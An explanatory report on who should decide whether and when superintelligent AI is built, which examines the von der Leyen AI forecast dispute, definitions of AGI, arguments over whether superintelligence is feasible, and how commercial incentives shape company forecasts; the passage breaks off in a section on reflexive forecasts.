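# Who should decide whether and when superintelligent AI arrives: companies, scientists or the public

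## What is being decided and who claims to decide it

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of December 2026, no publicly known system meets this definition. Several companies are trying to build one, and some of their chief executives say it is close. Many scientists outside the companies dispute that forecast, and some dispute the executives' standing to make it. Governments have to write budgets and laws in the meantime, so they act on one view or the other. The debate also involves a lesser milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable work.

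### The budget speech and the scientists' letter

One such dispute began with the budget of the European Union. As President of the European Commission, the EU's executive, Ursula von der Leyen (2025) argued for more flexible spending in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* on 20 May. She complained that ninety percent of the current budget had a fixed purpose from the start, and AI was her first example of why that no longer worked. She said the officials who negotiated the budget had expected AI to "approach human reasoning" around the middle of the century. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added, without giving a source. Her conclusion did not depend on that date, because she wanted room to react to whatever technology looked like at the end of the next budget cycle, which nobody could predict. She then went straight on to floods and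 heatwaves.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the sentence. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its own departments' professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four named people. Three of them run companies with money at stake. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic and Sam Altman heads OpenAI, which both train leading AI models, and Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which sells the chips. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The reply also contained a link to ChatGPT, and ICCL complained about this to the European Ombudsman. The Commission responded that its staff use AI daily but always under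 human oversight, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*.

On 10 November 2025 ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen. Its signatories came from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and within four days they numbered more than 200. They worked in cognitive science, computer science, ethics, psychology and sociology, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*. They called the executives' forecasts "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", in an extract reproduced in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). They asked her to retract the sentence, to examine companies' claims about their products diligently and to seek impartial scientific evidence. They worried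 that the Commission would lose the ability to judge the firms it regulates.

The extract names Amodei, Huang and Altman but leaves out Bengio, so a reader would conclude that the Commission had listened only to sellers. Even with Bengio included, three of the four people named are sellers, which is a poor sample, so the complaint about method still holds.

RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports the Commission's defence that it was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only saying that progress had been faster than older forecasts and that planners should prepare for several scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with the phrase "we expect", though "approach" leaves some room. Others also changed von der Leyen's wording when they reported it. She said AI would approach human reasoning, but MLex's summary said AI would reach it, and Combs's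 *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* described the affair as one about superintelligence. She used neither "superintelligence" nor "AGI" in the speech.

In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) point to another Commission document, the AI Continent plan, a programme for building up a European AI industry that anticipates a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Kris Shrishak, who signed the letter, works at ICCL, and Abeba Birhane leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin. They connect such language to public money and electricity, since the EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Their case is stronger here than on the budget speech, where the forecast was an illustration.

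### What happened in the year she named

By December 2026 the strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents that use software tools to carry out long tasks. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading companies. Their abilities are still more uneven than a skilled person's, strong in some kinds of work and unreliable in others.

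The substance of von der Leyen's claim has held up better than her critics expected. AI did approach human reasoning in 2026, at least in work such as programming. According to CADE, the signatories had stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning, a judgement that now looks poor.

Mathematicians raised a similar objection in 2026. Futurism reported that more than 150 mathematics experts had signed the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, which warns governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's ability to solve complex mathematical problems. Leiden University (2026) reported more than 2,300 endorsements by June. The declaration also calls for transparent practice and human judgement in mathematics, which applies however good or bad AI is at proofs.

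The procedural complaint in the letter to von der Leyen does not depend on what AI has done since. An official who repeats a seller's forecast may turn out to be right, but still had no way to tell it from a wrong one. The signatories wanted the Commission to be able to tell the difference, and it now has at least the staff for this. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office's AI safety unit has more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds.

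### Four questions

Much of the quarrel comes from treating separate questions as one. There are four:

1. Is superintelligence possible?
2. When will it come?
3. Does a given system already count as AGI or superintelligence?
4. Should anyone build it?

Whether superintelligence is possible, when it could arrive and whether a given system qualifies are questions of fact, although the last can't be settled without an agreed definition. Whether to build it is a choice that evidence can inform but not settle. Two people could agree on every date and every probability of disaster and still disagree about whether to build it, because one cares more about the diseases it might cure and the other about the people who never accepted the risk. An expert may deserve to be believed about the facts without having any right to make that choice for others.

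The budget speech was about timing, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence, published in 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, is about whether to build superintelligence at all. Its signatories want development prohibited until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Under this wording, scientists would judge whether development is safe and controllable, and the public would decide whether to consent to it. People can sign without taking a view on timing, which may explain why the signatories range from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, to Prince Harry and the conservative activist Steve Bannon. AI researchers are divided over the statement. Some fear extinction, while others, The Decoder noted, regard such warnings as exaggerated or even strategic.

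In her annual State of the Union address in September 2026, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that "CEOs of the most advanced companies" were saying it was time to slow down on self-improving models. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes this remark and the conclusion she drew from it: "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." She moved from what developers think to what Europe should want without arguing that Europeans have the same interests as the developers, or would strike the same balance between speed and safety.

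Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, traces von der Leyen's phrase for the policy, to "pace the frontier", to Amodei's essay of 12 September. Amodei urged rival laboratories to slow their capability gains, let third-party evaluators work inside them, and seek an antitrust exemption in Washington so that they could coordinate. Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed the plan three days later, arguing that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely.

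Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute objected to hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Her complaint is much like the one in the 2025 letter, although the executives were now asking for a slower pace. A critic who thinks the Commission too ready to take companies' word has to say so even when the companies urge caution. The official list of initiatives in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) supports Crider on one point. The Commission proposes to bring the main laboratories together and discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts", which leaves industry in the lead even though the Commission already has enforcement powers over the same models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute found the address unusually direct about the risks, but told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation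 of the most powerful systems.

### How a definition moves the answer

The term AGI predates the companies now racing to build AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) credits an early use to a writer named Gubrud and says Shane Legg coined the term separately in 2001, when he suggested it for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. According to the paper, it is still unclear how to measure general intelligence, and therefore how far away it is.

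The most precise definition so far comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, which defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides human cognition into broad abilities, measures an AI on each using adapted human test batteries, and combines the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI.

Suppose an AI system gets full marks on nine of ten equally weighted abilities and zero on the tenth, long-term memory storage. These scores are invented, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists memory storage among the critical deficits of the systems that researchers tested in 2024 and 2025. There is a fair case for calling the invented system AGI if the term means matching people at most cognitive work. If it means matching a well-educated adult in every ability, the system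 does not qualify, though its 90% average makes it look close.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging itself, because strength in one ability can then hide a collapse in another. One simple way to act on the objection is to replace the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

$$\frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90 \qquad\qquad \sqrt[10]{100^9 \times 0} = 0$$

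The system now scores zero. Nothing about it has changed, and neither has any test result.

Others reject human ability as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful sense, so matching it proves little about generality. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a definition based on a system that can do nearly any cognitive task humans can. The paper also criticizes this definition for leaving out physical tasks such as walking.

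Superintelligence has no comparable test. "Greatly exceeds" and "virtually all" are not quantified, and the press also uses looser definitions. Combs describes superintelligence as a hypothetical ability to develop reasoning skills beyond those of humans. On a generous reading, a system that outperforms every mathematician would already meet that description. Under the definition used here, it would also have to outperform the best lawyers, engineers and strategists by a wide margin.

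### Who claims a say

Six groups make claims on these questions. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, hold those models and most of the unpublished evidence about them. Academic scientists study AI and human intelligence, usually without the developers' access. Professional forecasters estimate dates and probabilities for milestones. They include superforecasters, whom researchers select for their accuracy on past questions rather than their knowledge of AI. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test developers' models or claims. Governments can fund, delay or forbid AI development. The public will live with the result and has its say mainly through elections.

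Companies and scientists overlap in this debate, although the press in early 2025 often presented them as opposing sides. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, contrasted Altman and Amodei, who saw AGI coming into view, with sceptical professors. But the best-known sceptic in his article was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who said that enlarging language models would never produce human-level AI. Hinton and Bengio, whose reputations come from academic research, were warning about the dangers of powerful AI. Hassabis runs one of the largest frontier developers and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Legg, who had helped to name AGI, co-founded the same company, and its researchers later published the Levels of AGI, a widely used scale of progress towards it.

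Many leading AI scientists, then, work for companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI futures at the University of Cambridge, told Barfield that people who think present techniques are very powerful are more likely to join a company that is betting on them. If he is right, some company researchers were optimistic before the companies paid them, and agreement among a hundred of them is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who formed their opinions independently. Agreement among the doubters who stayed at universities should be treated with the same caution.

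## How scientists argue about whether superintelligence is possible

Optimists in companies and sceptics at universities often mean different things by "possible". The word can mean that the laws of nature allow superintelligence, or that engineers could build it with existing methods. Few scientists in the dispute claim that superintelligence is physically impossible. They mostly disagree about whether existing methods can produce it.

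### The argument in principle

The case for possibility has three steps:

1. Human brains are physical systems, and they produce intelligence.
2. Nothing known makes the human brain the upper limit of intelligence.
3. Machines already exceed people in many fields.

If these hold, some machine could exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, even if nobody yet knows how to build it.

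Hardly any scientist disputes that brains are physical, but the claim that something else could do what a brain does is more contentious. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn attacked that claim from the 1980s onwards. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) reconstruct their position as holding that intelligence comes only from biological evolution, and that some feature of evolution probably can't carry over to machines. But Searle's best-known argument is about understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it well by following a rulebook. Superintelligence as defined here depends only on how good the answers are, so a machine that outperformed every lawyer and engineer while understanding nothing would still qualify.

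Another objection comes from mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that human mathematicians can see the truth of such statements where a machine cannot. His argument works only if human mathematicians are consistent and know that they are, and nobody has shown either. *Will AI Succeed?*, which defends the view that AI can succeed, discusses Lucas's argument alongside vitalist arguments, which hold that living things have something machines lack.

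Physics gives reasons to believe that machines could surpass the human brain. The brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on about twenty watts, and engineers face neither constraint. Fisher and Severini, discussing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, add that transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons. A machine that reasoned exactly like a good scientist, but a hundred times faster, would do a century of thinking in a year, and its owner could run a thousand copies. Such a human-level machine would already be close to superhuman, at least in work that is mostly thinking. But experiments would still take time, and ideas may be getting harder to find. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so a hundred times the thinking would yield much less than a hundred times the discoveries.

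Theodore Modis, who studies technological growth, argues that it follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. Some limit surely exists, but his argument gives no reason to place it near human ability. Modis's own forecasting shows how hard such limits are to predict. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92%, and it is still rising.

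Machines already outperform people in many fields. They have long beaten the best human players at chess, and AI weather models have beaten leading conventional ones on many measures of accuracy. No single system does all of this, but that matters less than it seems because a general system can use specialised ones as tools, much as a scientist uses a calculator. The main weakness of these examples is that they give only indirect evidence about fields where the best people still outperform machines.

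Bostrom thinks superintelligence is probably feasible, though Fisher and Severini say he accepts that nobody can guarantee this in advance. That seems about right. The argument that superintelligence is possible in principle is a good reason to reject claims that it is impossible, but engineers can't use it to work out what to build.

### Can present methods get there?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor said that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread". For superintelligence, the practical question is whether developers can build it by enlarging the neural networks they already train.

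Researchers who think superintelligence is possible point to scaling laws, the pattern in which a model's prediction errors shrink as developers add data and computing power. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and human researchers checked. But a model can get steadily better at prediction without gaining every ability that people have. Sarma and colleagues write that the central disagreement in forecasting artificial general intelligence is arguably whether scaling is enough.

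Doubters have different objections. Yann LeCun wants a design that learns an abstract model of the world from observation instead of predicting the next word. Others think neural networks lack causal reasoning and will need a more radical replacement. Data could also be a limit, since one estimate is that developers will use up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032, and it is unclear whether text generated by models can fully replace it.

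The most pessimistic doubters believe that present systems can't reach AGI or invent the designs that would, and that progress therefore has to wait for human insight. A single AI-invented design that clearly outperformed the best human ones would prove them wrong. The companies would probably see such a design first because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the most informative records of AI's part in AI research are private.

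### The intractability theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present what they say is a mathematical proof that supports such doubts. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so a human-like machine could exist, but they argue that no one could find it by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

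They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless data and may use any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs, each made up of a situation $s$ and a behaviour $b$ that a human might show in it, drawn from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Out of the set $B$ of all possible behaviours, a smaller set $B_s$ is human-like in situation $s$. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit $K$, for an algorithm $A$ that does slightly better than blind guessing:

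$$p_A \ge c + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that $A$ responds in a human-like way to a situation drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$. The score for blind guessing is $c$, the size of $B_s$ divided by the size of $B$. The number $n$ is the length of a situation's description in bits, and $\epsilon(n)$ is a margin that may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of $n$.

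Dr. Ingenia's method only has to do slightly better than guessing. Suppose a situation takes n = 10,000 bits to describe, about a long paragraph of text, and one of two possible behaviours is human-like. If the required margin is $1/n^2$, guessing scores 50% and she needs 50.000001%. Her method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success, like the margin, doesn't shrink too quickly as n grows. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They make it easy on purpose, because if even this is infeasible, building real human-level AI must be harder still.

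Their proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that mathematicians already know to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone supplies random strings of $n$ bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program beats a coin toss by more than a vanishing margin. The task is to tell which is true. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that this problem is intractable, meaning that, on the field's standard assumptions, no method can solve it in a feasible time once $n$ is large.

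Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method the labelled strings, treating strings as situations and labels as behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat many times and keep the program with the highest score.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

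Each step is quick, so the whole procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules that out, and van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist. They call this the Ingenia Theorem.

If the theorem applied to real human behaviour, training on human data would not be a workable way to reach human-level AI. Better chips or cleverer training would not help, because the resources needed would become astronomical as situations approached real-world complexity. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but fails rigorous ones.

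### Where the proof fails

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traced the error to van Rooij and colleagues' use of the symbol $\mathcal{D}$. They introduce $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human data, but the reduction feeds it strings that may have nothing to do with people. The method could fail on those strings and still work on human data, so there is no contradiction.

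If the method must instead cope with every such distribution, the proof works, as Guerzhoy accepts. But it then shows only that some efficiently computable patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A record of human chess moves, for instance, follows the rules of chess.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would make some tasks intractable that computers can already learn. Every step still works if "human-like AI" is replaced with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify ImageNet in 2012. The same reasoning would also make it intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is trivial. This second example addresses the possible reply that neural networks somehow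 managed an intractable task with ImageNet.

Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has, and then a proof that no feasible method can learn it. One could argue that human behaviour is hard to learn because people can carry out complicated algorithms, including some whose output is very hard to predict. But people usually need pen and paper to do this, and a learner that sees the intermediate steps has an easier task. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The networks that first mastered ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to natural images. Children are perhaps the best example, since their evolved biases help them learn to behave like people within a few years, from much less data than Dr. Ingenia has.

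Guerzhoy's objection succeeds because the theorem holds for arbitrary data, and nobody has shown that it applies to human data. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour *is* learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. That lack of proof is a problem only for people who call AGI certain, since one can forecast that it is likely without proving it inevitable.

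Even a repaired theorem would not settle whether superintelligence is possible, because it would be about machines that learn to act like people, and a superintelligent machine need not act like a person. For example, a chess engine that always finds a better move than a human would choose does badly on a test of how closely it plays like a human.

### The 2025 survey and what AI has done since

In 2025, many AI researchers doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society based in the United States, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

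The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. Roughly a fifth of respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% may come from a smaller group. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body). If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% is based on about 150 to 260 people.

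Press reports drew conclusions that the result alone did not support. Fortune (2025) presented it as support for LeCun's doubts about enlarging language models, although the question covered all current approaches. An article in Machine Learning Times used it to argue that AGI is unlikely in the near term, which follows only if new approaches are also slow to arrive. Neither reading implies that AGI is impossible. The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to machines with human-level performance or beyond.

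Models have improved a good deal since the survey. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from roughly 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro by early 2026. By the end of 2026, models were also finishing day-long programming jobs.

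The Olympiad results are evidence against critics' suspicion that language models only recombine what they have read. Sarma and colleagues note how hard it is to design a test that separates real generalisation from clever interpolation. The Olympiad comes close because its organisers set new problems each year, so a model can't copy the solutions from its training data.

Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about AGI as a whole. A computer can check each attempt at a mathematical problem, so an AI system can try many times and learn from what works. Computers can't check work in management or design this way. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini quote, argued that where nobody can say clearly what a good outcome is, AI has to learn from human examples and so won't do better than humans. Success in mathematics doesn't refute his argument, because mathematicians can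 say exactly what a good outcome is.

It is also debatable whether the 2026 systems are "current approaches" scaled up. They descend from the language models of 2025, with more training in reasoning and more use of tools. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of those who answered the question thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning explicit logic and rules. Someone who gave that answer could point out that a proof checker is a symbolic program. Still, the researchers' judgement that scaling was unlikely to work deserves less weight now than in March 2025, because they made it before they had seen a model reach gold-medal standard at the Olympiad or finish a day's programming on its own.

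### Is there a threshold to cross?

Some critics think superintelligence is too vague a concept to be called possible or impossible. Present systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which 100% means AGI, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Sarma and colleagues describe a Boston Consulting Group experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. If abilities grow this unevenly, there may be no moment when machines overtake "human intelligence" as a single quantity.

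A good objection to averaging scores across fields is that somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice can determine whether an AI ranks above humans. Suppose the best humans score 80 in each of mathematics, law and long-range planning, and an AI scores 99, 95 and 60. With equal weights, the AI is ahead, at about 85 to 80. If planning counts for half the total and the other two for a quarter each, the AI falls behind, at 78.5 to 80.

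"Better at every task" needs no weights. Let $a_t$ be the AI's score on task $t$ and $h_t$ the best human's score on it. The AI is better at every task in a set $T$ when

$$a_t > h_t \quad \text{for every } t \in T$$

If the AI in the example raises its planning score from 60 to 81, it is ahead under any choice of weights. Sarma and colleagues list a similar definition, "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", for systems that match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a threshold is still meaningful for an AI with uneven abilities, but its weakest abilities determine when it gets there.

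People would still have to agree on the tasks, on how many exceptions "virtually all" allows, and on how to score work such as settling a dispute fairly. A system could also be superhuman at breaking into computers years before it could plan a wedding, so a government that waited for the last ability before acting would respond too late to the dangerous ones.

### What evidence could settle it

Fisher and Severini hold that the possibility of non-biological intelligence can't be scientifically proven. They are right if the question is whether a machine truly understands. But if superintelligence is judged by what a machine can do, one working system would prove it possible. Failed attempts could never prove it impossible, because the next design might succeed. That would take a general impossibility proof, and the best-known attempt at one falls well short.

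| Evidence | What it would establish | Who could produce it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system that beats the best people on an agreed list of tasks | Superintelligence is possible | Most likely a frontier developer | Outside scientists with access to the system |
| A proof that no feasible method can produce such a system | Superintelligence is out of practical reach | Academics or companies | Any competent mathematician |
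| Results on unfamiliar tasks from much larger training runs | Whether present methods are running out | Frontier developers | Outsiders with access to the models and training records |
| Solutions to open mathematical problems | Present systems can go beyond known results in that field | Companies, or academics using their models | Anyone with the proof and the expertise, often with a computer's help |
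| Failures that persist across several generations of models | A weakness in present methods | Academics or companies | Either, if the tests and models are available |

Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence on scaling to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. They would look for robust performance on unfamiliar reasoning problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. Universities can't pay for such runs, but they can write the test questions and keep them secret until the model is finished, so the developer can't train on them.

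## How commercial incentives bend company forecasts

The companies that can afford the largest training runs see the results first, and most people hear about those results from executives. An executive who announces that superintelligence is near may be honestly reporting what the company's researchers have seen. But someone at the company has already chosen which evidence to present, how to define superintelligence and whom to tell, and each of these choices can make or lose the company money.

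### From private evidence to public statement

A company forecast starts with evidence that outsiders can't see, such as the test scores of an unreleased model. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI models could hardly produce a sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Anyone can check the first claim by trying an old model, but outsiders have to rely on the companies' own reports for the second, and they can't tell what less impressive records the companies left out.

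The company then has to define the milestone. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang how soon an AI could build and run a technology company worth a billion dollars, and suggested five to twenty years. "I think it's now," Huang answered, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops A Bombshell*, and added that "we've achieved AGI". He would count an AI that made a popular app, earned a billion dollars and then went out of business. This report uses AGI to mean AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and one hit app would not show that. Kahn (2026) noted in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that recent research papers had concluded that AGI had not arrived. Huang and the researchers could disagree about the same systems because they had set different tests.

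A company's definition of AGI can also push back the date it forecasts for AGI's arrival. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a highly capable system sold at a loss would not count as AGI.

Companies also choose their audiences. Altman made one of his boldest statements on the podcast of a16z, a venture capital firm. He said in the episode of 6 December 2026 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026). Earlier that autumn he had told OpenAI's employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs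 on, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Employees who hear such scenarios may conclude that no other employer offers work as important, which helps a company keep them.

A forecast's wording determines whether anyone can check it later. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", which would remain true even if powerful AI came in 2040. In a submission to the US government dated 6 March 2025, which Sarma and colleagues quote, Anthropic made the firmer prediction that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

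An early date can help or hurt the company with each of the groups that hear it:

| Audience | What an early date can bring the company | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Money for computing power, at a higher valuation | Lost trust if the date passes |
| Recruits | Researchers who want to take part | Staff who think the pace is reckless |
| Customers | Orders from firms afraid of falling behind | Orders from firms that prefer to wait for a better model |
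| Regulators | Support for data centres and power supply | New rules, liability and closer inspection |

### Reasons to say "soon" and reasons to say "not yet"

The need to raise money encourages AI companies to forecast early dates. A frontier developer has to pay for chips and electricity long before it knows what the next model will earn, and investors will accept years of losses more readily if they expect AGI at the end of them. Barfield observed that predictions like those of Altman and Amodei help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy. Anthropic's forecast of March 2025 fits this incentive. Amodei repeated it to business and political leaders at Davos in January 2026, saying he expected models to perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

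A company's warning about AI can also serve as advertising for the company. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies have made big investments that "have to pay off". In his paraphrase, they say the technology is so dangerous that only they can operate it, which leaves everyone else dependent on them.

Other incentives encourage companies to say that superintelligence has not yet arrived. A company that describes its product as nearly superintelligent invites regulation, and if the product later harms someone, the victim's lawyers can quote the description in court. Many frontier developers also have safety policies that impose extra duties once the company declares that a model has reached a specified level of ability, called a capability threshold. Those duties cost money and can delay a release, so a company has a reason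 to find that its newest model falls just short of the threshold.

Nvidia sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, and Huang's interview with CBS in September 2026 shows the pull of that incentive. He said there was a "0% chance" that the world would end by 2030 and called predictions of catastrophe irresponsible, according to Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He also argued that governments should hold companies to existing law before writing new rules for AI. President Trump had rejected calls for more regulation on similar grounds days earlier. Weeks before the interview, Huang had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) recalled in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. The two remarks are compatible, since a person can advise caution without expecting catastrophe, but the later one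 gives regulators much less reason to act.

Huang's statements of March and September also show how a company can act on both incentives at once. He said that AGI had already arrived and that the chance of catastrophe was zero. Customers who believed him would buy more chips, and governments that believed him would have little reason to regulate those customers.

AI companies sometimes support regulation. By September 2026, OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, although its chief executive had earlier argued that regulation would hinder AI companies, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). A large developer may prefer one national law to many state laws, or may expect to afford compliance more easily than a small competitor. Whether a company has an interest in supporting or opposing regulation therefore depends on the specific rule.

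### How much to discount an interested speaker

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in response to evidence, gives a way to weigh such statements. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that superintelligence will arrive within five years, and let $S$ be the event that a particular executive says it will. Then

$$P(H \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(S \mid H)\,P(H) + P(S \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

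The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A listener starts with a belief of 20%. The executive is raising money and would make the statement with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. Hearing it raises the listener's belief only a little:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.66} \approx 27\%$$

Now the same statement comes from someone who stands to lose by it, such as the head of a software company whose product superintelligence would make worthless. She would say it with probability 0.3 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false:

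$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.06}{0.10} = 60\%$$

Her statement is much stronger evidence than the executive's, even though she is less likely to speak up when it is true. This is because she is 6 times as likely to make the statement when it is true as when it is false, compared with 1.5 times for the executive.

A listener who ignores the executive altogether also makes a mistake, though a smaller one, unless the executive would say the same thing whatever the facts. In that case the likelihood ratio is 1, and the listener should keep the original estimate of 20%. Bias of this kind is never a reason to go below 20%, so people are wrong to treat a sales pitch as proof of the opposite.

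Silence from a speaker with a stake in the outcome can be more informative than speech. In the example, the executive keeps quiet with probability 0.1 if superintelligence is coming and 0.4 if it isn't, so his silence should lower the listener's estimate of its probability from 20% to about 6%. Outsiders should therefore pay attention when a company that needs investors stops giving early dates or moves them back.

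Counting executives is a poor way to strengthen the evidence, because they court many of the same investors and hire from the same small group of researchers. Five statements, each as informative as the first, would raise belief from 20% to about 65% if the executives' errors were independent. Because they share these influences, the fifth statement adds much less than the first.

Huang's 0% is a special case because, if $P(H)$ is exactly zero, the formula returns zero whatever anyone observes. No evidence could then change the forecast, so a forecaster who only means "very unlikely" should give a number above zero.

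### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about technology, unlike one about the weather, can change the chance of the event it predicts by altering what engineers and investors do. Such forecasts are called reflexive. The best-known example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who went on to co-found Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling about every year. He later revised this to every two years.

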